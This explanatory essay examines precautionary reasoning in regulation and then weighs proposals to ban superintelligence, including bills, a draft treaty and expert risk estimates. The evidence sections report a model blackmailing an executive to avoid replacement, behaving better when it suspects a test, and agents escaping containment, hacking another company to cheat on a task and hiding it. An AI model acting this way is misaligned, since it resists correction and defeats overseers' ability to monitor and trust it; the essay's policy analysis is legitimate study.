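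Some dangers appear only after release, as when a child loses friends over five years of talking to a chatbot. The government must then either choose between a ban and a milder rule using the evidence it has, or allow a gradual release and stop it if the early results are bad. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) argues for going slowly because restraint now preserves the chance to halt later if the technology proves too dangerous.

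The same paper judges that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. It is fair to count the learning that a pause would have prevented. But the lack of significant harm is weaker evidence that the risk was worth taking, just as a driver getting home safely without a seat belt does not show that seat belts are unnecessary.

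### When nobody knows the probability

For a new product, even the 1% in the example may be a guess. In *‘We simply do not know’* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguishes risk, where people can assign probabilities to outcomes, from Knightian uncertainty, where they know what might happen but not how likely it is.

A government can sometimes choose a policy knowing only a range for the probability of danger. If engineers can only narrow that probability to between 0.5% and 3%, the cap is still the right choice, because the whole range lies above 0.15% and below 3.4%. Sunstein calls this break-even analysis. In one of his examples, a regulation costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. An agency should adopt it even if it doesn't know where in that range the benefits lie.

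If estimates of the probability of harm range from 1% to 10%, the threshold falls inside that range, so people can't tell which side of it they are on and the calculation gives no answer. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises this problem about protecting AI systems that might be able to suffer. Another prominent example is the estimated probability of AI catastrophe, which people cite in favour of prohibiting superintelligence.

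Sunstein rejects treating every possibility as equally likely because he considers it arbitrary. In the electricity example, a minister who gave "dangerous" and "safe" equal chances would put the probability of danger at 50% and ban the agents. Another minister who knew no more, but divided the possibilities into "safe", "slightly dangerous" and "very dangerous", would get different probabilities.

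### Guarding against the worst case

Another approach, the maximin rule, doesn't use probabilities. A government following it chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrated the rule in 2006 with a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Anyone who doesn't know the odds would be wise to take the $50 gamble.

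Maximin would be a ridiculous rule for everyday life, since the worst outcome of crossing the road is death. Gardiner therefore limited it with three conditions that he took from the philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care little about what they could gain by taking the risk.
- The risky option has outcomes that they can hardly accept.

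He added that the threat must be realistic. Hopster, who defends a version of the precautionary principle for climate policy, reports that all scholars working on the principle seem to agree on this requirement. European judges similarly refused to accept bans based on mere conjecture.

Few AI products meet all these conditions. Purpose-built nudification apps have almost no legitimate benefits, but there is enough evidence of their harm to judge a ban without assuming the worst case. Chatbot toys come closer, because nobody knows how likely serious harm is and most families would lose little if the toys were banned. But Gardiner had disasters such as climate change in mind, and slower speech development isn't a disaster of that kind.

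The condition about gains is the hardest for broader bans to meet. An article in Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology that needs a maximin approach. Sunstein objects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He adds that if a precaution sacrifices almost nothing, the argument for it is sound but trivial. Gardiner's conditions therefore fit a narrow ban on one dangerous use much better than a ban on AI as a whole.

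Sunstein also imagines a society facing 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious hazards it knows are likely. If it spent heavily to eliminate all 1,000, it could ruin itself and have nothing left for the dangers most likely to hurt people. Sunstein's earlier article *Maximin* (2020) called the rule generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", though attractive under certain conditions.

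He does think officials can compare the sizes of gains and losses without probabilities. Suppose that allowing a technology would bring anywhere from a $10 million loss to a $2 billion gain each year. Under maximin, officials would ban it, even though a country can easily survive a $10 million loss. But a ban would be sensible if the worst outcome were a collapse of the banking system and the best were a slightly faster payment app.

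A cautious government can still use probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on bad outcomes. People may be pessimistic because they can't assign exact probabilities, or they may give disasters extra weight even when they know the odds. The formula can include that extra weight. A government that counted each euro lost in a blackout as three would lower its threshold from 3.4% to 1.1%. At a probability of 1%, it would still choose the cap, but it would need much less new evidence to change its mind.

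### Losses with no clear limit

So far H has been a single figure, but a disaster can turn out far worse than expected. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that people who don't understand how a system works can't rule out extreme losses, even after learning from new data. The probability of a loss may then fall only slowly as the loss gets larger, which statisticians call a fat tail.

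Suppose that the electricity agents have a 1% chance of causing a €500 billion loss, a 0.1% chance of causing a €5 trillion loss, a 0.01% chance of causing a €50 trillion loss, and so on. Each possibility adds €5 billion to the average loss, so the total has no limit. If each loss ten times larger were instead a hundred times less likely, the possibilities would add €5 billion, €0.5 billion, €0.05 billion and so on, and the total would stay below €5.6 billion.

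With a fat tail, the answer can depend on the largest loss the government includes. If it stops at €50 trillion, the average loss is €15 billion. The ban still averts ten percentage points more of that loss than the cap does, or €1.5 billion, which is less than its extra cost of €1.7 billion. If the government also includes a €500 trillion loss with a probability of one in 100,000, which is too small for any study to measure, the ban averts €2 billion more than the cap, which exceeds its extra cost.

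Nordhaus (2010) replied that Weitzman's result holds only under limited conditions about the kind of uncertainty and people's aversion to risk, which is a good reason not to apply it to every frightening product. Most consumer products could not destroy more than their users have, and the largest possible loss from a toy or an image generator is far below €50 trillion. For technologies that might cause a global disaster, the government should publish the result under several limits on H. If only the most extreme limit favours a ban, this will show readers that the case for the ban depends on harm that extreme being possible.

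### Whether precaution forbids itself

If a tiny chance of an enormous loss is enough to justify a ban, the same reasoning can justify rejecting the ban, since the ban might also lead to an enormous loss. The philosopher Neil Manson made this objection in 2002 to what he called the catastrophe principle, which requires a remedy whenever an activity might lead to catastrophe. For example, a ban on AI in biology might prevent an engineered plague, but it might also prevent the discovery that would have stopped a natural one. A government can't decide which outcome to fear more if it considers only whether each is possible.

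Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) makes a similar complaint about strong versions of precaution. Regulating and doing nothing both create risks, so a principle that forbids every step that might cause harm forbids both and "leads in no direction at all". People think it gives guidance because they notice only some of the risks. They feel losses more strongly than gains they never receive, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. For example, a teenager's death after months of talking to a chatbot is easy to remember, while cases where a teenager felt better after talking to one go unreported.

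This doesn't refute the weaker version in the Rio Declaration, which calls only for cost-effective measures. Kaivanto points out that this version allows regulators to weigh both kinds of mistake. The strictest versions rule this out because they would keep a ban until science showed that the damage will not occur, a higher standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. Some advocates of the opposing "innovation principle" make the opposite error by refusing to let speculative harms hold back a useful product.

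The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to defend the precautionary principle against Manson's objection. According to a review of his book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, each version of the principle combines a harm, a level of knowledge about it and a recommended precaution. Steel requires the precaution to be proportionate, meaning both consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

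Suppose a legislature wants to ban anything that might contribute to a teenager's suicide. That rule would cover companion chatbots, but it would also forbid banning them, because some Replika users said the app had halted their suicidal thoughts, so a ban might contribute to a suicide too. To be consistent, the legislature has to demand stronger evidence than a possibility of harm. It could, for example, require repeated tests in which a product encouraged self-harm. Some companion chatbots would meet that condition, while those users' accounts alone would not show that a ban causes deaths. Under the efficiency requirement, the legislature would then have to ask whether forbidding the dangerous replies would protect teenagers just as well as removing the chatbots.

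Steel's test exposes bad arguments for a ban, but it doesn't determine how much money or freedom a given reduction in risk is worth. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proved that two plausible versions of the principle are hard to reconcile with accepting any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Governments accept such trade-offs constantly, for instance when they allow international flights that could spread a pandemic. *There is no core to precaution* goes further, arguing that no single rule, including Gardiner's, can capture what careful people do. Its examples are the varied precautions of navigators. A captain in fog slows down, posts a lookout and sounds the horn, and stays in port only if the fog is bad enough.

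## Judging the case for prohibiting superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that is much better than people at nearly every mental task. Some campaigners and legislators want to prohibit it before anyone builds it, because they fear that people could not control it and that it might kill everyone. No other proposed AI ban concerns such a severe harm, but the direct evidence is unusually thin because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet.

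### A public statement, two bills and a draft treaty

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

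Legislators followed in September 2026. Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP, introduced a bill written by the campaign group ControlAI. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban, which they summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, have also drafted a treaty and describe it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

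| Proposal | What it would prohibit | When the prohibition would end |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Draft treaty | Training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, and research that leads towards superintelligence | When developers can build it safely, possibly after decades |
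| British bill | AI that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police | No end date or condition |
| American bill | AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity | Never |

The American bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules.

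Neither bill was likely to pass when it appeared. Bills like Sobel's rarely become law without government support, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains. More than 70 members of Parliament asked the prime minister to back Sobel's bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The American bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

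### Moving the burden of proof to developers

Under the public statement, superintelligence would stay illegal as long as scientists disagreed about its safety. Drug companies work under a similar rule, but they can win approval with results from their own trials, whereas no AI company can produce a scientific consensus by itself.

Requiring public support is even more unusual, because a medicine doesn't have to be popular to go on sale. Supporters of the prohibition can answer that a patient may refuse a medicine, but nobody could opt out of living alongside a superintelligence.

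The British bill moves the burden differently. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft of Sobel's bill, would make it a crime to recklessly risk developing superintelligence. A court would presume that a developer had created a substantial risk if its work materially improved a "precursor skill". These skills include hacking, manipulating people into doing harm, acquiring money and developing weapons, all without meaningful human direction. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer ignored the risk or went ahead when a reasonable person would have stopped. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

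The draft also requires the Home Secretary to justify precautions to Parliament before prescribing them for developers. The Home Secretary must explain what dangers the precautions address, how each one would help and why they restrict no more than necessary, and must review this reasoning at least every six months. This evidentiary rule is stricter than those in most AI bans, but it covers only the precautions. Parliament would settle the case for the prohibition itself by passing the bill.

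### The theoretical argument

The case for a ban begins with how companies make AI. An automated training process adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well, so engineers don't write its behaviour line by line. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can read a model's goals from its weights or be certain how it will act in situations unlike its training. If such a system became much more capable than people, it might disempower them deliberately, for example to stop them from building a rival, or destroy them as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

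This reasoning describes a way disaster could happen, but not how likely it is. The argument depends on at least five claims: that companies will build systems that surpass people, that these systems will pursue goals of their own, that some of those goals will conflict with human survival, that people will fail to correct the systems in time, and that the systems will then succeed. Two people can find every claim plausible and still disagree widely about the risk. Someone who gives each claim a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the risk at about 8%, while someone who gives each claim a 90% chance should put it at about 59%.

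Critics can also point out that training often produces systems that do what people ask. Showing that developers have imperfect control of a system's goals falls far short of showing that those goals would lead it to kill everyone. Supporters reply that people can survive a mistake in today's models and engineers can try to fix it, but that this might not be true of a mistake in a superintelligence. That is a good reason to take the argument seriously despite its uncertain steps, but nobody has tested the theory on the kind of system it describes.

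### Laboratory tests of misbehaviour

Researchers can test weaker systems for the behaviour that the theory predicts. In June 2025 Anthropic, a leading AI company, gave its model Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In 96% of runs, the model tried to blackmail him.

Critics usually object that the researchers designed the situation to leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. A high rate of blackmail in one artificial story is almost no evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. The model may also have been continuing the story as fiction, with blackmail as the obvious next scene.

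Anthropic's results weaken that last explanation. In a variation where the model first considered whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 7% of those where it concluded that it was a test. This is more worrying than the 96%, because it suggests that a model can behave better when it suspects that someone is checking. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes how pre-release tests become less reliable when models game them. A bad result can therefore be stronger evidence of a hazard than a good result is of safety.

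### The incidents of 2026

The incidents companies disclosed in 2026 are better evidence in one respect, because the systems broke into real computers. In July, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions and tried to hide it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, reports that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach and that Anthropic and Meta have also acknowledged that their systems hacked into other companies.

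The OpenAI case is one incident, despite the number of agents involved, because they came from the same company and influenced one another. The agents were working to complete a task, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they were trying to take power or that OpenAI could not switch them off once it noticed. Sanders's office also selected the most alarming messages, such as "We should obey collective", from tens of thousands, and a few odd sentences are poor evidence of a system's goals.

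Opponents of a ban can reasonably call this a security failure and ask for better containment. Supporters can reply that it happened during a safety exercise at a leading AI company. If OpenAI took two weeks to notice agents cheating on an assignment, it is hard to be confident that it would quickly notice more capable agents doing something worse. The incident is strong evidence that current controls can fail, but weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would want to harm anyone.

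### Expert estimates of catastrophe

People often ask experts for a probability because neither theory nor incidents provide one. Everything below comes from Scher and colleagues, except the two forecasting results.

| Who | Estimate | What they were estimating |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher, 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" |
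| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | 38% of them gave at least 10% | An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task |
| AI specialists in a 2022 forecasting tournament | 3% (median) | AI causes human extinction by 2100 |
| Skilled general forecasters in the same tournament | 0.38% (median) | The same |

Averaging these figures would make no sense because they concern different outcomes. A civilisation could suffer a catastrophe without dying out. The 2023 survey also set no date and assumed that companies had already built AI that outperforms people.

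Each group of experts also has a weakness. Only about 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey answered it, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. Knowing how to build a model doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on the world. The general forecasters earned their good records on questions that resolved within a few years. Company leaders know their products well, but some critics suspect that their frightening predictions also advertise how powerful those products are. That doesn't explain Bengio's estimate, since he is an academic.

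The most serious criticism applies to all the estimates. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimating the risk of extinction is not meaningful because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on a fifth of the days when they forecast a 20% chance of rain, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction that way.

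But refusing to estimate the risk doesn't remove it, and the harm is so severe that even the lowest figure in the table matters. A 0.38% chance of killing eight billion people is equivalent, on average, to about 30 million deaths. Scher and colleagues point out that governments already take strict precautions against much smaller risks, for example in the nuclear industry. If a ban reliably prevented a loss this large, even a tiny probability of that loss would justify it. The estimates therefore matter less than whether a ban would work and what other effects it would have.

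### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Many politicians and researchers think governments should not base regulation on such predictions. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against mass casualties, saying the state needed an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of ordinary computers. For example, stopping a chatbot from giving out a poison recipe would do little good if a criminal could find the same recipe with a search engine.

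*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these arguments and replies that demanding too much evidence leads governments to neglect some risks. It gives several reasons why the available evidence is lopsided. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are much harder to measure than others, and an unprecedented accident leaves no record until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew. A shuttle with a one in ten chance of disaster on every flight would still complete nine safe flights in a row 39% of the time.

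They also compare calls for more evidence about AI with those of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. The comparison is a good reason to check who pays for research. But it's a poor answer to a particular critic, who may not be paid to ask for better evidence and may be right that the evidence is weak. California's prediction that violent video games would harm children also sounded reasonable, but the evidence for it was weak.

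Casper and colleagues argue that regulation should first aim to find and study the risks, and they list 15 goals for doing so. Their argument therefore supports making companies report incidents and document their systems much more directly than it supports prohibiting superintelligence. By the same argument, a government can't reasonably use a lack of evidence, a common excuse for doing nothing, as a reason not to require disclosure, because disclosure would provide that evidence.

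After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise the state. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), accepts evidence beyond observed harm, including modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and tests in which people try to make a system misbehave. One of its examples is that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do terrible damage.

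The nuclear example is convincing because physicists had a well-tested theory of what happens in a bomb. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a superintelligence would do. The California report itself says that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm, and it takes no position on any particular law.

Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's lead writers, also led a 2024 article saying that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy". The two positions are consistent, because a government can accept simulations as evidence and still demand very good ones before it passes a law that is hard to reverse. A permanent ban with prison sentences is about as committal as a policy can be, and much more so than a duty to report incidents.

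The latest International AI Safety Report doesn't settle the dispute either. More than 100 experts led by Bengio wrote it, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, it makes no specific policy recommendations. heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* says that systems have become better at working autonomously and that a risk of losing control remains. Computer Weekly emphasises the experts' uncertainty about how AI will develop and which safeguards would work. The report came out in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents escaped.

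Waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense for a toy, which a government can withdraw after the first injuries, but not for extinction. Critics can still fairly ask for evidence of the steps that would come first, such as agents that copy themselves to outside computers or keep working after someone tries to shut them down. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Whether the July incident was enough of a warning depends on how drastic the proposed action is.

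### Defining something that doesn't exist

A British minister told the House of Lords in January that people still disagree about the definition of superintelligence and whether anyone can achieve it (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). In a debate three days later, supporters of an international moratorium had a good reply (Hansard, 2026). A committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock had proposed in 1984 that scientists should not grow a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days. One speaker pointed out that the committee set this limit long before scientists could grow embryos for that long (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*).

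Governments can therefore ban something in advance. But the 14-day limit on embryo research is easy to apply because laboratories can count days, and states could ban blinding lasers early because doctors knew what a laser does to an eye. Superintelligence has no such measure, and each proposal handles that problem differently.

The American bill covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is a much lower bar than outperforming all humans at nearly everything. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that "superintelligence" usually means AI beyond artificial general intelligence, which would only equal human reasoning. Current commercial models already outperform most people at many kinds of programming, mathematics and writing. The bill's summary doesn't say whether the comparison is with an average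 person or the best expert, so a court might find that the bill bans models already on sale.

The British bill judges a system by what it could do to the state, not by how intelligent it is. A fairly unintelligent program that could shut down every police computer might therefore qualify, while a brilliant one that only proved theorems would not. Proving that a system could overpower the armed forces would also be difficult without a real attempt, so authorities would probably rely on the precursor skills. An inspector can test whether a model has become better at hacking, but many companies want that ability for legitimate security work.

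The draft treaty limits the amount of computing used to train a model, which inspectors can check. Training above 10²⁴ calculations would be illegal, and training above 10²² would need approval. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous model, so they chose a low limit. It would prohibit training a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that used about four times the limit. Existing models could stay in use.

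Even that limit would become less safe over time. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after five years a model trained at the legal limit would be as capable as one that needs 32 times as much computing today. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better methods, so governments would have to monitor research as well as computers. A ban that regulators can check would cover far more than the superintelligent systems people fear.

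### Whether milder rules could work

One alternative is to require approval before a company releases a powerful model. The American bill would do this for advanced AI that falls below its definition of superintelligence. But OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal exercise, so a rule that applied only at release would not have stopped them. The bill would also require companies to submit plans before they begin development, which is closer to when the danger arises.

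Other milder rules could set security standards for internal tests, require companies to report escapes within days and let inspectors examine systems during training. Six days after introducing his ban, Sobel, as chair of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for a single AI regulator and "proportionate" rules in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The British government is also considering narrower national security measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that takes the danger seriously, praised Sanders and Casar for acting but wanted "a more measured approach".

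Meta and OpenAI said they would stop development if a system became too dangerous for their safeguards, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Such promises place little burden on the public, but each company decides for itself when it has reached the limit, and its competitors can carry on if it stops.

Scher and colleagues think no licence can solve the main problem, because neither regulators nor companies know how to make a superintelligence safe. This is a strong objection to licensing a finished superintelligence. If the regulator demanded proof of safety, the licence would amount to a ban, and if it accepted less, it would be guessing that the system was safe. The objection is weaker against licensing the next model, which may be only slightly more capable than the last. A regulator could approve one model at a time and stop when the test results became worrying. This would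 work only if dangerous abilities appeared gradually and showed up in the tests.

### Lost benefits and countries that don't comply

How much benefit a ban would sacrifice depends heavily on what it prohibits. ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026) argues that AI's benefits are already tangible while many of the worst risks are speculative, and that more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Casar also hopes for medical breakthroughs and says the bill would not pause all AI. Both may be partly right. Doctors could keep using existing systems, but they would lose whatever better ones would have discovered, and nobody can measure that loss in advance. The future benefits ITIF describes are also predictions, so they deserve the same scrutiny as predictions of disaster.

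If advanced AI would have cured diseases sooner, delaying it would mean that some people die who could have been saved. Defenders of a ban answer that a cure arriving ten years late would still help later patients, while extinction would end all later progress. This is a good argument for accepting a delay, though a late cure would not help the people who die in those ten years.

Foreign competition is a bigger difficulty. ITIF says that China will not stop just because the United States does. When Sanders proposed a moratorium on building data centres, Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman, made a similar argument in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (2026), published by his office, saying that slowing down would let China write the rules. Supporters of the treaty largely accept that a ban by one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might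 gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that the gain would probably be a couple of years if China joined but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere.

A six-month delay could be valuable if researchers used it to solve a particular safety problem, but it could also do harm by giving the lead to a less careful developer. An American ban alone would therefore avert only a small share of the danger, and possibly none, however large the danger is.

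Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that an international ban is possible because no government wants a technology that would take away its own power. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as supporting a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. The two executives' statements commit them to little while nobody else is pausing, but they suggest that competition, and not only disagreement about the danger, keeps companies going.

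A shared interest isn't enough if each country suspects the others of cheating. The draft treaty would have inspectors track the specialised chips that companies use to train models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Chips are easier to find than software because few factories can make the best ones. But the inspections might leak secrets, and Scher and colleagues concede that the system could help authoritarian governments, damage financial markets and give up America's lead. They also say the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

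### What finding would lift the ban

The public statement's condition depends on a scientific consensus, but nobody has decided how to tell when scientists have reached one. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) found no genuine mechanism for forming a consensus on AI policy and proposed that NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, create one modelled on the UN's climate panel. That panel chooses scientists from many countries, sends its drafts through several rounds of outside review and records disagreements. The UN has since set up a scientific panel on AI, which might eventually do this work, though Bommasani thought its role was still unclear.

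Public support is easier to measure but just as hard to define. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its statement, 64% of respondents wanted no superhuman AI until someone proved it safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development, according to a comment on plex's (2025) forum post *Statement on Superintelligence*. The poll is evidence of caution, but it doesn't establish what level of support would justify lifting a ban or whose citizens would count.

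A more basic problem is that both bills define superintelligence by what it can do, so even a system proved completely safe would remain illegal. Someone who signed the public statement because they hoped for a safe superintelligence one day should want a clause saying how to lift the ban. Sanders and Casar could answer that Congress can always repeal a law, but without such a clause the law would set no standard for researchers to meet.

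A workable clause might require several independent teams to predict how new models will behave in unfamiliar situations, and to detect dangerous goals that other researchers have deliberately hidden in them. The teams would have to succeed repeatedly as the models became more capable. Researchers could run this test on systems well below superintelligence, much as biologists used weakened bacteria to investigate their fears about recombinant DNA. Failure would be a strong reason to keep the ban, but success would be harder to interpret, because a method that works on weaker systems might fail on a much more intelligent one. No experiment permitted under the ban could remove all of that doubt, so governments would have to decide beforehand how much of it they could accept.
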